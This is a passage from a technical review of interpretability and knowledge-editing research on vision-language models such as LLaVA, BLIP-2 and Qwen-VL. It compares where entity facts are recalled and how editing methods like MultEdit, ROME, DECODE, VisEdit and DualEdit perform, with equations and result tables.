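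| Basu and colleagues, attention | nothing | transfer from the phrase to the last position | 16–17 |
| Cohen and colleagues, swapping | hidden states at image positions | which entity the model names | switch near layer 20 |
| Venhoff and colleagues, attribution | visual tokens, by adding noise | sensitivity to each block's output | middle to late |
| Venhoff and colleagues, probes | nothing | entity information at question positions | middle to late |
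| Ashok and colleagues | nothing | answer probability at the last position | 15–25 |

Only the tracing experiment points to the early layers, and only it changes the wording of the question. The most likely explanation is that the early MLP blocks establish what the question refers to. When they process "this building", they may prepare later layers to find a building in the image. Attention in the middle layers then brings the entity's identity to the text positions, and the remaining layers recall the fact. Restoring the early outputs would restart this process and bring back "Seattle", even though the fact comes from a later layer.

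This account fits most of the evidence, but nobody has tested the whole sequence in one experiment. The first attention layer may also carry some entity information to the phrase "this building", which a probe averaged over the whole question could miss. Training probes on only the last token of that phrase, using photos of particular buildings, could test this.

The disagreement affects which layers researchers choose to edit. Basu and colleagues edited early layers based on their tracing results. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) cites other tracing work and considers only the second half of the backbone.

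### Other models

The earliest tracing tool for vision-language models also pointed to late layers, but for a reason that may not apply to LLaVA. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) studied BLIP, in which a question encoder reads the image through cross-attention and a decoder then writes the answer. The researchers added noise to the image encoder's output and asked questions about colours. Restoring the question encoder helped only at its last layer, and restoring the decoder helped mainly at its last three.

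Palit and colleagues suggest that the final layers may override earlier ones. This is plausible because BLIP's later layers read the noisy image again and can corrupt a state that a researcher restored in an early layer. A small effect from restoring an early layer therefore doesn't mean that the layer is unimportant in normal use.

Newer models can use partly different components for images and text even when they perform similar steps. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) examined Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, including factual recall. For each task, they found one circuit for images and one for text, each a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that reproduces most of the model's performance. On average, the two circuits shared only 18% of their components.

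The researchers then swapped parts of the two circuits. Swapping the parts at question positions or at the last position had little effect, but swapping the parts that process the image and the equivalent text made the circuits perform no better than with random components. The main difference therefore lies in how the models process the image before it affects the question.

Back-patching improved accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 points across the five tasks, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. It helped factual recall much less.

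| Factual recall | Text accuracy (%) | Image accuracy (%) | Gain from back-patching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5 | 68.1 | 0.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4 | 45.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7 | 66.5 | 1.8 |

Back-patching should have helped more if these models failed mainly because useful representations formed too late at the image positions. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that identifying the entity may take more processing at the question positions, which agrees with Cohen and colleagues' interpretation.

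Gemma-3-12B has a 14-point gap in Nikankin and colleagues' results but none in Venhoff and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that Nikankin and colleagues used the same 1,265 pictures for every model, without removing entities that a model couldn't recognise, so their gap includes failures of recognition as well as recall.

Researchers traced several newer models in 2026, but mostly for tasks other than recalling facts about entities:

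- *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) studied conflicts between what a picture shows and what a model has learned. In models including Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, it exchanged attention outputs at the last position and searched for a continuous band of layers that could switch the answer from one source to the other.
- *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covered models including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. It corrupted all the visual tokens with enough noise to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored single components to study why models report objects that aren't in the picture.
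- Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, found that visual tokens change little across most of the 18 layers of PaliGemma-3B, and that attention to them peaks near the end. Their tests used counting and captioning.

Shanbhag and colleagues also copied the states at image positions from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, which hardly changed the output. They take this as proof that the visual representations barely change. But few layers remain after that to process the image positions, so almost any replacement there might have had little effect. Copying the same early states into the middle layers changed the output more.

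These results can't show whether the newest models recall entity facts early or late. Evidence from Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggests that extensive image training can move recognition earlier, but those two models differ from LLaVA in many other ways.

### What tracing leaves open about the encoder and connector

Most of these experiments change or read something after the image has passed through the encoder and connector, so they can show where the backbone uses the entity's identity, but not how much of the recognition happened before the backbone.

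In their fixed-state experiment, Cohen and colleagues held the image positions at their layer-0 states until layer 20, so the backbone hardly processed them before then. LLaVA-MORE still named almost 50% of its recognised entities with the SigLIP encoder and over 30% with CLIP. For these entities, the visual tokens must already have contained enough information for the backbone to identify them. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more layers of processing. The encoder seems to affect how early the backbone can identify an entity, though each version of LLaVA-MORE also had its own trained connector and backbone.

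Swapping all image states at one layer, as Cohen and colleagues did in the backbone, would not distinguish one encoder layer from another. In LLaVA, all image information passes through every encoder layer and then the connector, so replacing all the encoder's hidden states at any layer with those from another picture gives exactly the same visual tokens as using the other picture from the start. The same is true of replacing the connector's whole input or output, so every site would get a perfect score. The method works in the backbone only because text positions can keep information they received before the swap.

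Tracing inside the encoder therefore has to restore only part of a layer. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) corrupted a picture and restored one patch at one layer in CLIP and several vision-language models. They then compared the effect of restoring the patch with how much it overlapped the described object, such as "the lady with the blue shirt". The correlation was only 0.06 in CLIP and about 0.05 in LLaVA-1.5. Some patches with large effects lay completely outside the object, which is possible because the encoder spreads information across patches.

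The overlap measure probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Kumar S and colleagues divide the area shared by the patch and the object's bounding box by their combined area, so a patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 1/20, or 0.05. One of their main examples has a large effect and an overlap of 0.049, so that patch may lie on the object. Their descriptions also refer to visible features, so the experiment doesn't test how the encoder identifies a particular person or building.

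Probes could help here by comparing the encoder's output, the visual tokens and each layer of the backbone on the same photos. Venhoff and colleagues trained theirs only on question positions in the backbone. They also compared LLaVA's visual tokens with the backbone's word vectors and found that the two point in almost unrelated directions, with average absolute cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.08. But a visual token can identify the Space Needle without resembling any word, so this comparison doesn't show whether the tokens identify the entity. If a probe could tell the Space Needle from the CN Tower in the visual tokens but not at the early question positions, the encoder and connector would already have supplied the distinction, and the delay would lie in the backbone.

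## Changing weights at different depths of the language backbone

Editing the language backbone requires choosing a layer. Basu and colleagues chose an early one because their causal traces of LLaVA pointed to the first few MLP blocks. Most other methods change the last layers, where forcing a new answer is easiest. The choice of layer affects which other questions receive the new answer and whether editing a fact in text also changes answers about pictures.

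### MultEdit: editing an early layer

MultEdit, the method that Basu and colleagues built on their traces, changes the output matrix $W$ of a single MLP block. Suppose LLaVA answers "Portland" when asked "Which city is this building in?" about a photo of the Space Needle. The edit takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the photo and the question, and record the vector $k$ that enters $W$ at the last token of "this building". This is the key.
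2. Treat the output of $W$ at that token as a free vector $z$. Keep all weights fixed and adjust $z$ by gradient descent to minimise $-\log P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{photo}, \text{question}, z)$. The result, $z^*$, is the value.
3. Replace $W$ with the matrix $\hat{W}$ that minimises

$$\lVert \hat{W}k - z^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \hat{W} - W \rVert^2.$$

Zhou and colleagues use the same objective, but with several keys at once. Setting the derivative to zero gives

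$$\hat{W}\,(\lambda I + kk^\top) = \lambda W + z^* k^\top, \qquad \hat{W} = (\lambda W + z^* k^\top)(\lambda I + kk^\top)^{-1}.$$

An ordinary processor can compute this directly, without further training. The resulting rank-one change moves the output at the edited token a fraction $k^\top k / (\lambda + k^\top k)$ of the way from the old value to $z^*$. Basu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so the output moves 99% of the way when $k^\top k = 1$ and half way when $k^\top k = 0.01$.

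ROME uses a matrix $C$ to reduce the edit's effect on common inputs. MultEdit has no such matrix and protects other questions only by keeping the change to $W$ small. The change still affects any other key $x$ in proportion to $k^\top x$.

### How well the early edit worked

Basu and colleagues first tried MultEdit on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, mostly about well-known places, people and companies. The average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and was 0.76 when they paraphrased the question. Accuracy on unrelated visual questions fell by 1.5%.

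They then inserted facts about rare landmarks, using questions such as "In which country is this island located?" The average probability of the correct answer reached 0.83, and 0.79 when the questions were paraphrased. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4%.

These are good results, but the tests were fairly easy. The paraphrases came with the same photo, and no test used a second photo of the same building or a text-only question. The results therefore can't show whether MultEdit changed the entity fact or only the answer for one photo.

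The unrelated questions may also have missed the most likely side effect, which is that the edited model answers "Seattle" for photos of other buildings too. Layer 2 gave the best results among layers 0 to 5, and the key there at "this building" probably depends heavily on the words themselves. The same question about a photo of a different building could therefore produce a similar key. Basu and colleagues took their unrelated questions from a general set and a set about film directors, and they did not design either set to test for this.

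The baselines were limited too. Basu and colleagues compared MultEdit with unrestricted fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that limited how far the weights could move, but not with MEND, ROME or an edit to the connector. MultEdit's lead over fine-tuning could come from its closed-form update as much as from its choice of layer.

### Comparing early, middle and late layers

An experiment in the appendix of the MultEdit paper varies only the depth of the edit. Editing the early layers identified in the traces worked best, but editing middle or late layers also raised the probability of the new answer considerably.

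This comparison puts late layers at a disadvantage, because Basu and colleagues made every edit at the last token of the phrase that refers to the image. The model produces its answer at the end of the question, so attention in a layer after the edited one has to carry the change from that token to the end. In LLaVA, an edit above layers 16 and 17 comes after most of this transfer.

In the last layer, the method cannot work at all unless the phrase ends the question. No attention block remains to move the change, so for every entry of $z$,

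$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[-\log P(\text{Seattle})\big] = 0,$$

and gradient descent has nothing to follow. The experiment therefore shows that early layers are a good place to edit the representation of "this building". It doesn't show that they are better than late layers edited at the end of the question, which is where late edits normally take effect. A fairer test would use one method that can act at every depth, as Wu and colleagues did when they moved MEND to earlier layers.

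### Why editors usually choose the last layers

In a 32-layer backbone, MEND and KE usually change the MLP blocks in the last three layers (29 to 31, counting from zero). Fine-tuning usually changes only the last layer. Cheng and colleagues (2023) did this, as did Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *MC-MKE*, a benchmark that separates errors in recognising an image from factual errors.

Work in 2026 continued to focus on middle and late layers. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned the last of 36 layers in Qwen3-VL and the last of 48 in Gemma 3. For two other methods, they searched for the best layer, but only among middle and late layers. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) updates the last seven layers together with the connector. *Towards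 Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* selects layers separately for each edit, but excludes the first half of the backbone.

Late layers are popular because they have a simple relationship to the answer. Leaving out normalisation, the score of a possible next token $y$ is

$$s_y = u_y \cdot (h + m),$$

where $m$ is the output of the last MLP block at the end of the question, $h$ is the rest of the residual stream and $u_y$ is a fixed vector for token $y$. Suppose "Portland" leads "Seattle" by $g$. The shortest vector that an editor can add to $m$ to make the two scores equal is

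$$\delta = g\,\frac{u_{\text{Seattle}} - u_{\text{Portland}}}{\lVert u_{\text{Seattle}} - u_{\text{Portland}} \rVert^2}.$$

If the two token vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, and $g = 4$, then $\delta = 2(u_{\text{Seattle}} - u_{\text{Portland}})$. Adding $\delta$ raises the score of "Seattle" by 2 and lowers that of "Portland" by 2, which makes them equal. A slightly longer vector puts "Seattle" ahead. A rank-one change to the output matrix produces that vector whenever the same key appears, and no later layer can weaken or reverse the change.

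A change to an early layer, by contrast, passes through dozens of attention and MLP blocks before it affects the answer, so an editor has to search for a suitable value, as MultEdit does in its second step.

The late edit has two drawbacks. First, the key at the end of the question probably reflects the kind of answer the model is about to give as well as the building in the photo, so the same question about another building may have a similar key and also get the answer "Seattle". Second, the model has no layers left to use the new fact in another step of reasoning, such as naming the city's state.

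### Correct names without the facts that go with them

Nikandrou and colleagues' results are what one would expect if late edits mostly change the final answer. Their benchmark, CulturalBind, covers 1,090 cultural concepts, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. For each model, they chose concepts that it had failed to recognise and taught it to give the right name for one photo. They also tested the following:

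- Image generality: can the model name another example of the concept, such as a different nadaswaram?
- Image portability: can it answer a background question about the photo, such as "In which region is this wind instrument commonly played at weddings?"
- Text portability: given only the name, can it describe what the concept looks like?

| Score (%) | Reliability | Image generality | Image portability | Text portability |
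|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned connector | 98.5 | 25.1 | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned last layer | 100.0 | 63.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, MEND in last layer | 92.3 | 85.9 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned connector | 98.7 | 22.6 | 20.6 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned last layer | 100.0 | 70.3 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MEND in last layer | 93.1 | 85.9 | 13.8 | 17.8 |
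| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned connector | 99.4 | 22.5 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned last layer | 100.0 | 62.4 | 17.4 | 20.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MEND in last layer | 86.6 | 62.7 | 15.9 | 20.6 |

Late edits taught the models to name the concept, often in new photos too, but the models rarely answered the background questions. Text-only questions bypass the connector, so the text portability scores in the connector rows are also the unedited models' scores. The late edits all scored slightly lower, so learning to name a concept in a photo, such as a nadaswaram, did not help the models describe it.

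Nikandrou and colleagues also compared a sample of image portability answers before and after editing. Across the three models, 98 answers changed from wrong to right, 75 changed from right to wrong, and 1,132 stayed the same.

They suggest that the edits may come too late in the backbone. If a model recalls facts in earlier layers, an edit near the end can make it say "nadaswaram" without giving those layers the information they need to recall facts about the instrument. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' account of late recognition.

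But depth can't be the whole explanation, because a connector edit takes effect before any layer of the backbone, yet it improved image portability by only 2 to 5 points over fine-tuning the last layer. The connector edits may also have made the models output the right name without creating a useful representation of the entity, since they seldom worked on a second example. The models also lacked some of the facts to begin with. When Nikandrou and colleagues asked about background facts in text, across the whole benchmark, these three models scored only 32% to 43%.

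Repeated late edits can also damage the model. After 250 consecutive edits to the last layer, the average score on all measures fell almost to zero in both Qwen3-VL models.

### Do text edits carry over to pictures?

If the model uses the same stored facts to answer questions with and without pictures, an editor could correct a fact using only text and expect the answers about pictures to change too. This would be convenient because text is much easier to collect than suitable photos.

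Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?*, tested this with false facts. In one example, they edited the model in text to say that William Gibson wrote *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, then showed it a picture of the book and asked who wrote it. They also measured stability, which is how often the model still correctly answers the same kind of question about a different entity, such as *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

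The table combines their results with those in the paper's supplementary material, which states that fine-tuning changed only the last layer. The stability scores are for questions with pictures.

| Score after a text edit (%) | Text question | Picture question | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 28.5 |
| BLIP-2, MEND | 97.4 | 60.3 | 33.2 |
| BLIP-2, ROME | 90.8 | 27.0 | 39.7 |
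| MiniGPT-4, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.7 | 45.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, MEND | 99.8 | 65.5 | 48.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, ROME | 98.4 | 29.8 | 49.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 30.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 46.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | 57.9 |

In all three models, the methods whose edits carried over best to pictures also had the lowest stability, although the differences in stability were small in MiniGPT-4. Edits made by fine-tuning the last layer carried over almost perfectly, but this isn't good evidence of shared storage, because a model that answers "William Gibson" to any question about an author will also give that answer for a picture of the right book.

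ROME is a better test because it ties the edit to the key at the end of the book's name. A question about "the book in the image" doesn't contain the name, so the edit takes effect only if some other position produces a similar key in the edited layer. Late recognition would explain why this often fails. Some failures may instead occur simply because the model couldn't recognise the entity at all, as Fang and colleagues do not describe removing such entities.

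### Do the two kinds of question use the same neurons?

Fang and colleagues then looked for the neurons behind each answer. Here a neuron is one entry of the vector between the two matrices of an MLP block. To measure how much a neuron with activation $a$ contributes, they raised its activation from zero in ten steps and added up the gradients of the correct answer's probability $P$:

$$\text{Attr} = \frac{a}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{\partial P(ja/10)}{\partial a}.$$

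They counted a neuron as important if this score was above 0.15. For each fact, they found the important neurons for three questions:

- "Who is the author of the book in the image?", with the picture;
- "Who is the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*?", in text;
- "What is the book in the image?", with the picture.

They then calculated what share of the neurons for the full picture question also appeared in the set for the text question. ROME's text edits changed the answer about the picture in 75.7% of cases where the share was at least 15%, but in only 1.5% of cases where it was at most 5%.

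This large difference suggests that picture and text questions share storage for some facts and not for others. But it is only a correlation, and easy recognition could cause both the overlap and the successful transfer. When a model recognises an entity easily, perhaps because it can read the title on a book's cover, it may process the picture question much like the text question. Even in the high-overlap group, the two questions shared on average only 18% of the picture question's neurons after ROME edits.

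Fine-tuning worked on pictures in more than 99% of cases in both groups. In the low-overlap group, the average share of common neurons was 21% after fine-tuning and 4% after ROME. Fang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates a shortcut from the wording of the question to the answer. They also note that the fine-tuned models reused fewer of the neurons for identifying the book. This evidence is weaker because the shares were small for both methods. In the high-overlap group, they were 3% after fine-tuning and 6% after ROME, and in the low-overlap group, they were 2% and 3%.

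Text edits also carry over poorly to images that a model generates. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits for 2,971 subjects on models that produce both text and images. Edits in layers 4 to 10 changed the text answers but mostly didn't show up in the generated images. This is only indirect evidence about the models in this comparison, because drawing an entity is a different task from answering a question about it.

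### Editing text and image neurons separately

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, studied the opposite problem, in which a model may give the new answer when given a photo but return to the old one when the question is in text alone. They argue that the two answers depend on different neurons, and their method, DECODE, edits both sets.

To find the neurons, they asked for the same fact in three ways. For the singer Cher, the text question was "What is Cher's birth name?" The image question showed a photo and asked for the original name of "the person in the photo". A combined question gave both the photo and the name. They then scored each neuron $i$ by

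$$s_i = a_i\,(u_y \cdot w_i),$$

where $a_i$ is its activation at the last position, $w_i$ the vector it adds to the residual stream when its activation is 1, and $u_y$ the vector for the answer token $y$. The score estimates how much the neuron directly raises the score of the answer.

In InstructBLIP, the 50 highest-scoring neurons for text questions hardly overlapped with those for image questions, with a similarity of 0.018. The sets for image and combined questions were almost the same, with a similarity of about 0.93. The text neurons were mostly in deep layers, and the image neurons were in shallower ones. In LLaVA and Qwen-VL, most of the highest-scoring neurons for all three kinds of question were in deep layers. Text and image neurons overlapped little in LLaVA, but their similarity was about 0.3 in Qwen-VL.

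Fu and colleagues conclude that the models store facts about an entity in separate pathways for text and images, but the scores don't establish this.

The score counts only a neuron's direct effect on the answer. A neuron in layer 2 that helps identify Cher, and so allows later layers to recall the name, may get a score near zero. We therefore can't tell from the score whether early layers take part in recall.

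A high-scoring neuron may also have nothing to do with the fact. When Fu and colleagues asked InstructBLIP which country the Angora rabbit comes from, its top text neuron promoted words such as "England" and "Australia", but its top image neuron promoted "hole", "golf" and "course". Some of the image neurons may be active for many photos, whatever they show. Comparing the top neurons for photos of different entities would test this.

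The same problem causes some of DECODE's failures. In an edit about the common yellowthroat, a New World warbler, the chosen text neuron promoted words such as "war" and "Ward", so the edit affected the spelling of the answer more than the fact. In other cases, the model didn't recognise the bird in the photo clearly enough to select useful image neurons.

### What happened when the questions were split

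DECODE adds a learned vector to $w_i$ for each chosen neuron. Fu and colleagues used the top 40 text neurons and top 40 image neurons in LLaVA and Qwen-VL, and 20 of each in InstructBLIP. In LLaVA this changes at most about 330,000 weights, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the weights in one layer. They trained the text neurons on the text question and the image neurons on the image question, in separate stages, with a penalty for changing other predictions.

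The table compares DECODE with fine-tuning and FiNE, an earlier method that also edits selected neurons. Locality here is the average similarity between the model's outputs before and after the edit, for unrelated questions with and without images.

| Score (%) | Text question | Image question | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, fine-tuning | 98.2 | 99.4 | 26.5 |
| InstructBLIP, FiNE | 68.3 | 86.5 | 44.5 |
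| InstructBLIP, DECODE | 96.3 | 91.7 | 45.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning | 99.7 | 100.0 | 20.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, FiNE | 92.7 | 97.0 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, DECODE | 94.5 | 91.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen-VL, fine-tuning | 98.2 | 98.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen-VL, FiNE | 79.8 | 92.3 | 18.5 |
| Qwen-VL, DECODE | 92.7 | 97.6 | 81.2 |

DECODE best balanced performance on the two kinds of question with locality, but the failure it addresses is less general than the paper suggests. Fine-tuning was at least 98% reliable on both kinds of question in every model. Fine-tuning's very low locality suggests that it made the models give the new answer far too often, much as in Fang and colleagues' tests. SERAC showed the largest split, with about 27% on text questions and over 99% on image questions. But SERAC doesn't edit the model's own weights, so its failure is no evidence of where the model stores facts.

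The results after each stage of DECODE are more informative, because they show what happens when only one set of neurons changes.

| LLaVA-1.5 after editing | Text question (%) | Image question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text neurons only | 65.9 | 25.8 |
| Image neurons only | 63.9 | 88.5 |
| Text neurons, then image neurons | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| Image neurons, then text neurons | 93.5 | 93.8 |

If the two pathways were truly separate, training the image neurons on the image question should have had little effect on text questions. Instead, it worked on text questions almost as often as training the text neurons did. In InstructBLIP, where the two sets hardly overlapped, editing only the image neurons gave 86.7% on text questions. (That row of results nearly duplicates another row in the same table, so it may contain an error.)

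A likely reason is that a neuron can influence an answer without being among the 50 that contribute most to it, so many of the same weight changes can affect two answers that have different top neurons. The effect was much weaker in the other direction in LLaVA, where editing the text neurons changed only a quarter of the answers about photos. Anyone who needs a new fact to hold with and without a picture should therefore train the edit on both kinds of question and check the same questions about other entities.

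## Changing hidden states at image and text positions

An editor can also change the model's hidden states while leaving all of its weights unchanged. A small added network, called an adapter, sits between two layers of the backbone and alters the hidden states passing from the lower layer to the upper one. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

An adapter can act on image positions, text positions or both, so researchers can directly compare edits at each. Weight edits in the backbone don't allow this comparison because a layer uses the same weights at every position.

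### Finding a layer for VisEdit

VisEdit, the editor from *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, changes hidden states at image positions only. Its developers used two measurements to decide where to place its adapter.

The first measurement estimates how much each attention or MLP block contributes directly to the answer. Leaving out normalisation, a block with output $r$ at the last position adds $u_y \cdot r$ to the score of the answer token $y$, where $u_y$ is again the fixed vector for that token. The measure combines two quantities:

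$$C^p = \frac{\exp(u_y \cdot r)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(u_{y'} \cdot r)}, \qquad C^v = \frac{u_y \cdot r}{\max_{r'} |u_y \cdot r'|}, \qquad C = \sqrt{C^p\, C^v}.$$

$C^p$ is the answer's probability if this block's output were the whole residual stream. $C^v$ compares the block's contribution with the largest from any block. If $C^p$ is 0.25 and $C^v$ is 0.64, the combined score $C$ is 0.4.

On MMEdit's visual questions, deeper layers contributed much more than shallow ones in LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. When the researchers repeated the calculation with wrong answers, the contributions were about ten times smaller and no longer rose steadily with depth, so the original pattern depends on the answer. However, like DECODE's neuron scores, the measure doesn't include indirect effects.

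The second measurement tests which parts of the image affect an attention block. Let $a$ be the block's output at the last position. The researchers added strong random noise to the hidden state of one visual token, kept the others fixed and computed the new output $\tilde{a}$. The token's contribution is

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\tilde{a} \cdot a}{\lVert \tilde{a} \rVert\, \lVert a \rVert}\right),$$

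which is 0 if the output keeps its direction and 1 if it reverses. Repeating this for every visual token gives a heatmap of the image.

In layers 0 to 10 of LLaVA-1.5, the important patches showed no recognisable pattern. In layers 10 to 18, they sometimes matched the question, though with a lot of noise. In layers 19 to 30, they mostly covered the objects named in the question, such as the traffic light in a question about its colour. The evidence is a set of example heatmaps, with no score for how often they match the right object.

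The researchers concluded that early layers gather the question at the last token, and deeper layers then use it to extract the relevant details from the image. They therefore placed the adapter at layer 19 in BLIP-2, 18 in LLaVA-1.5 and 17 in MiniGPT-4, much later than the layers Basu and colleagues chose from their causal traces.

### How VisEdit changes the image positions

Suppose an editor wants the answer "Seattle" for a photo of the Space Needle. VisEdit works in four steps:

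1. Run the model on the photo, the question and the new answer together, and store the hidden states $H_e$ at the chosen layer.
2. When a new input arrives, take its hidden states $H_v$ at the image positions. Cross-attention lets each of them collect information from the stored edit:

$$D = \mathrm{softmax}\big(H_v W_1 (H_e W_2)^\top\big)\, H_e W_3.$$

3. Use a second small network, the influence mapper, to give each image position $n$ an intensity between 0 and 1:

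$$c_n = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(f_1(h_n) \cdot f_2(q_e)\big).$$

Here $h_n$ is the hidden state at that position, $q_e$ is the stored hidden state at the last token of the edit's question, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are small MLPs.

4. Replace $h_n$ with $h_n + c_n d_n$, where $d_n$ is row $n$ of $D$.

If a patch of the tower gets an intensity of 0.9 and a patch of sky gets 0.1, the edit mostly affects the tower.

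A new edit needs no gradient steps, but the adapter and mapper need training beforehand. They have 21 million weights in BLIP-2 and 33 million in LLaVA-1.5, and training took about two days on two GPUs. The training loss rewards the new answer on the edited input, on rephrased questions and on similar images, and penalises changes to unrelated answers. Other terms train the mapper to give high intensities to related images and low intensities to unrelated ones, and to follow the heatmaps from the second measurement.

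Text-only questions have no image positions, so VisEdit can't change their answers, and its text locality is always 100%, as with vision-side edits.

Like a connector edit, VisEdit normally makes the same change to a photo whatever the user asks about it, because the mapper uses only the question stored with the edit. MMEdit doesn't test for this, because its unrelated questions come with other images.

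### VisEdit's results

| Score (%) | BLIP-2, questions | BLIP-2, captions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | LLaVA-1.5, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 98.8 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| Text generality | 98.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| Image generality | 97.9 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 93.6 |
| Image locality | 92.3 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 96.2 |

On visual questions with LLaVA-1.5, MEND reached 92.3% reliability and 81.1% image locality, both lower than VisEdit's scores. But the two methods differ in much more than where they make the change, and VisEdit's training images and rephrasings came from the same generators as the test items.

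The researchers also removed parts of VisEdit one at a time, using LLaVA-1.5 and the visual questions.

| Version | Reliability (%) | Image locality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full VisEdit | 96.0 | 94.1 |
| Mapper not trained to give unrelated images low intensities | 95.5 | 86.7 |
| Mapper not trained to give related images high intensities | 94.1 | 93.7 |
| Mapper not trained on the heatmaps | 93.7 | 90.2 |
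| No influence mapper | 93.1 | 83.8 |

The influence mapper raises image locality by about 10 points and reliability by about 3. It seems to help mainly by distinguishing unrelated images from related ones, since removing that part of the training alone lowers image locality by 7 points. Removing the heatmaps, which train the mapper to select the right region within an image, lowers it by 4.

In one example, an edit made LLaVA-1.5 say that a skateboarder was playing football. The heatmap highlighted the same region before and after the edit. The researchers take this as evidence that VisEdit turned the skateboard's representation into one of a football. However, the stored hidden states include those of the new answer, so the adapter may have copied the answer into that region.

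### DualEdit adds text positions and a gate

Shi and colleagues argued that VisEdit neglects the text. They found that the average text token in LLaVA-1.5 received much more attention than the average visual token. This comparison is misleading, because 576 visual tokens share the attention that goes to the image. If half of all attention went to the image and half to 30 text tokens, each text token would still get about 19 times as much as each visual token.

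In their second, more informative test, they added noise to the hidden states at image positions, text positions or both, and measured how much the model's output changed. The most sensitive layers differed between image and text positions, and the effect of adding noise to both was not simply the sum of the separate effects.

Their editor, DualEdit, has two cross-attention adapters with separate weights, one for text positions at layer 16 and one for image positions at layer 19. It has no influence mapper. Instead, a gate decides whether to use the adapters at all, based on the cosine similarity

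$$\text{sim} = \frac{h_e \cdot h_i}{\lVert h_e \rVert\, \lVert h_i \rVert},$$

where $h_e$ is the hidden state at the last token of the edit and $h_i$ the one at the last token of the new input. If the similarity is above a threshold (0.8 for BLIP-2 and 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5), both adapters are active. Otherwise the original model answers.

The last token can collect information from both the image and the question. Shi and colleagues found that its hidden state separated edited from unrelated inputs well, while the hidden states of ordinary visual or text tokens did not. The gate could also let DualEdit leave answers to other questions about an edited photo unchanged, which VisEdit can't do.

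On visual questions, DualEdit reached 98.3% reliability and 99.9% image locality on BLIP-2, and 96.9% and 99.6% on LLaVA-1.5. For VisEdit on BLIP-2, Shi and colleagues report 97.3% reliability and 84.9% image locality, lower than the 98.8% and 92.3% in VisEdit's own paper. By the original figures, VisEdit is slightly more reliable than DualEdit on BLIP-2, but DualEdit scores clearly higher on image locality.

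### Comparing image and text positions

Shi and colleagues also tested each adapter alone, without the gate, in the same four layers. They describe this as an experiment on LLaVA-1.5, but the numbers match the BLIP-2 results elsewhere in the paper.

| Position and layer | Reliability (%) | Text locality (%) | Image locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 16 | 97.8 | 85.3 | 71.3 |
| Text, 17 | 97.8 | 86.7 | 71.9 |
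| Text, 18 | 97.7 | 92.4 | 71.9 |
| Text, 19 | 97.8 | 89.2 | 80.1 |
| Image, 16 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 76.7 |
| Image, 17 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Image, 18 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 75.6 |
| Image, 19 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 78.0 |

This comparison is much fairer than most comparisons of the connector and the backbone, because the model, task and type of adapter stay the same. Edits at text positions were about 2 points more reliable than edits at image positions in every layer. They also changed some text-only answers, which edits at image positions can't do. Image locality was slightly better for edits at image positions in layers 16 to 18 and slightly worse in layer 19.

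The order reverses when the task is writing captions. The next table shows BLIP-2's reliability with the gate on.

| Adapters | Visual questions (%) | Captions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text positions only, layer 16 | 97.8 | 82.6 |
| Image positions only, layer 19 | 95.9 | 94.0 |
| Both | 98.3 | 96.9 |

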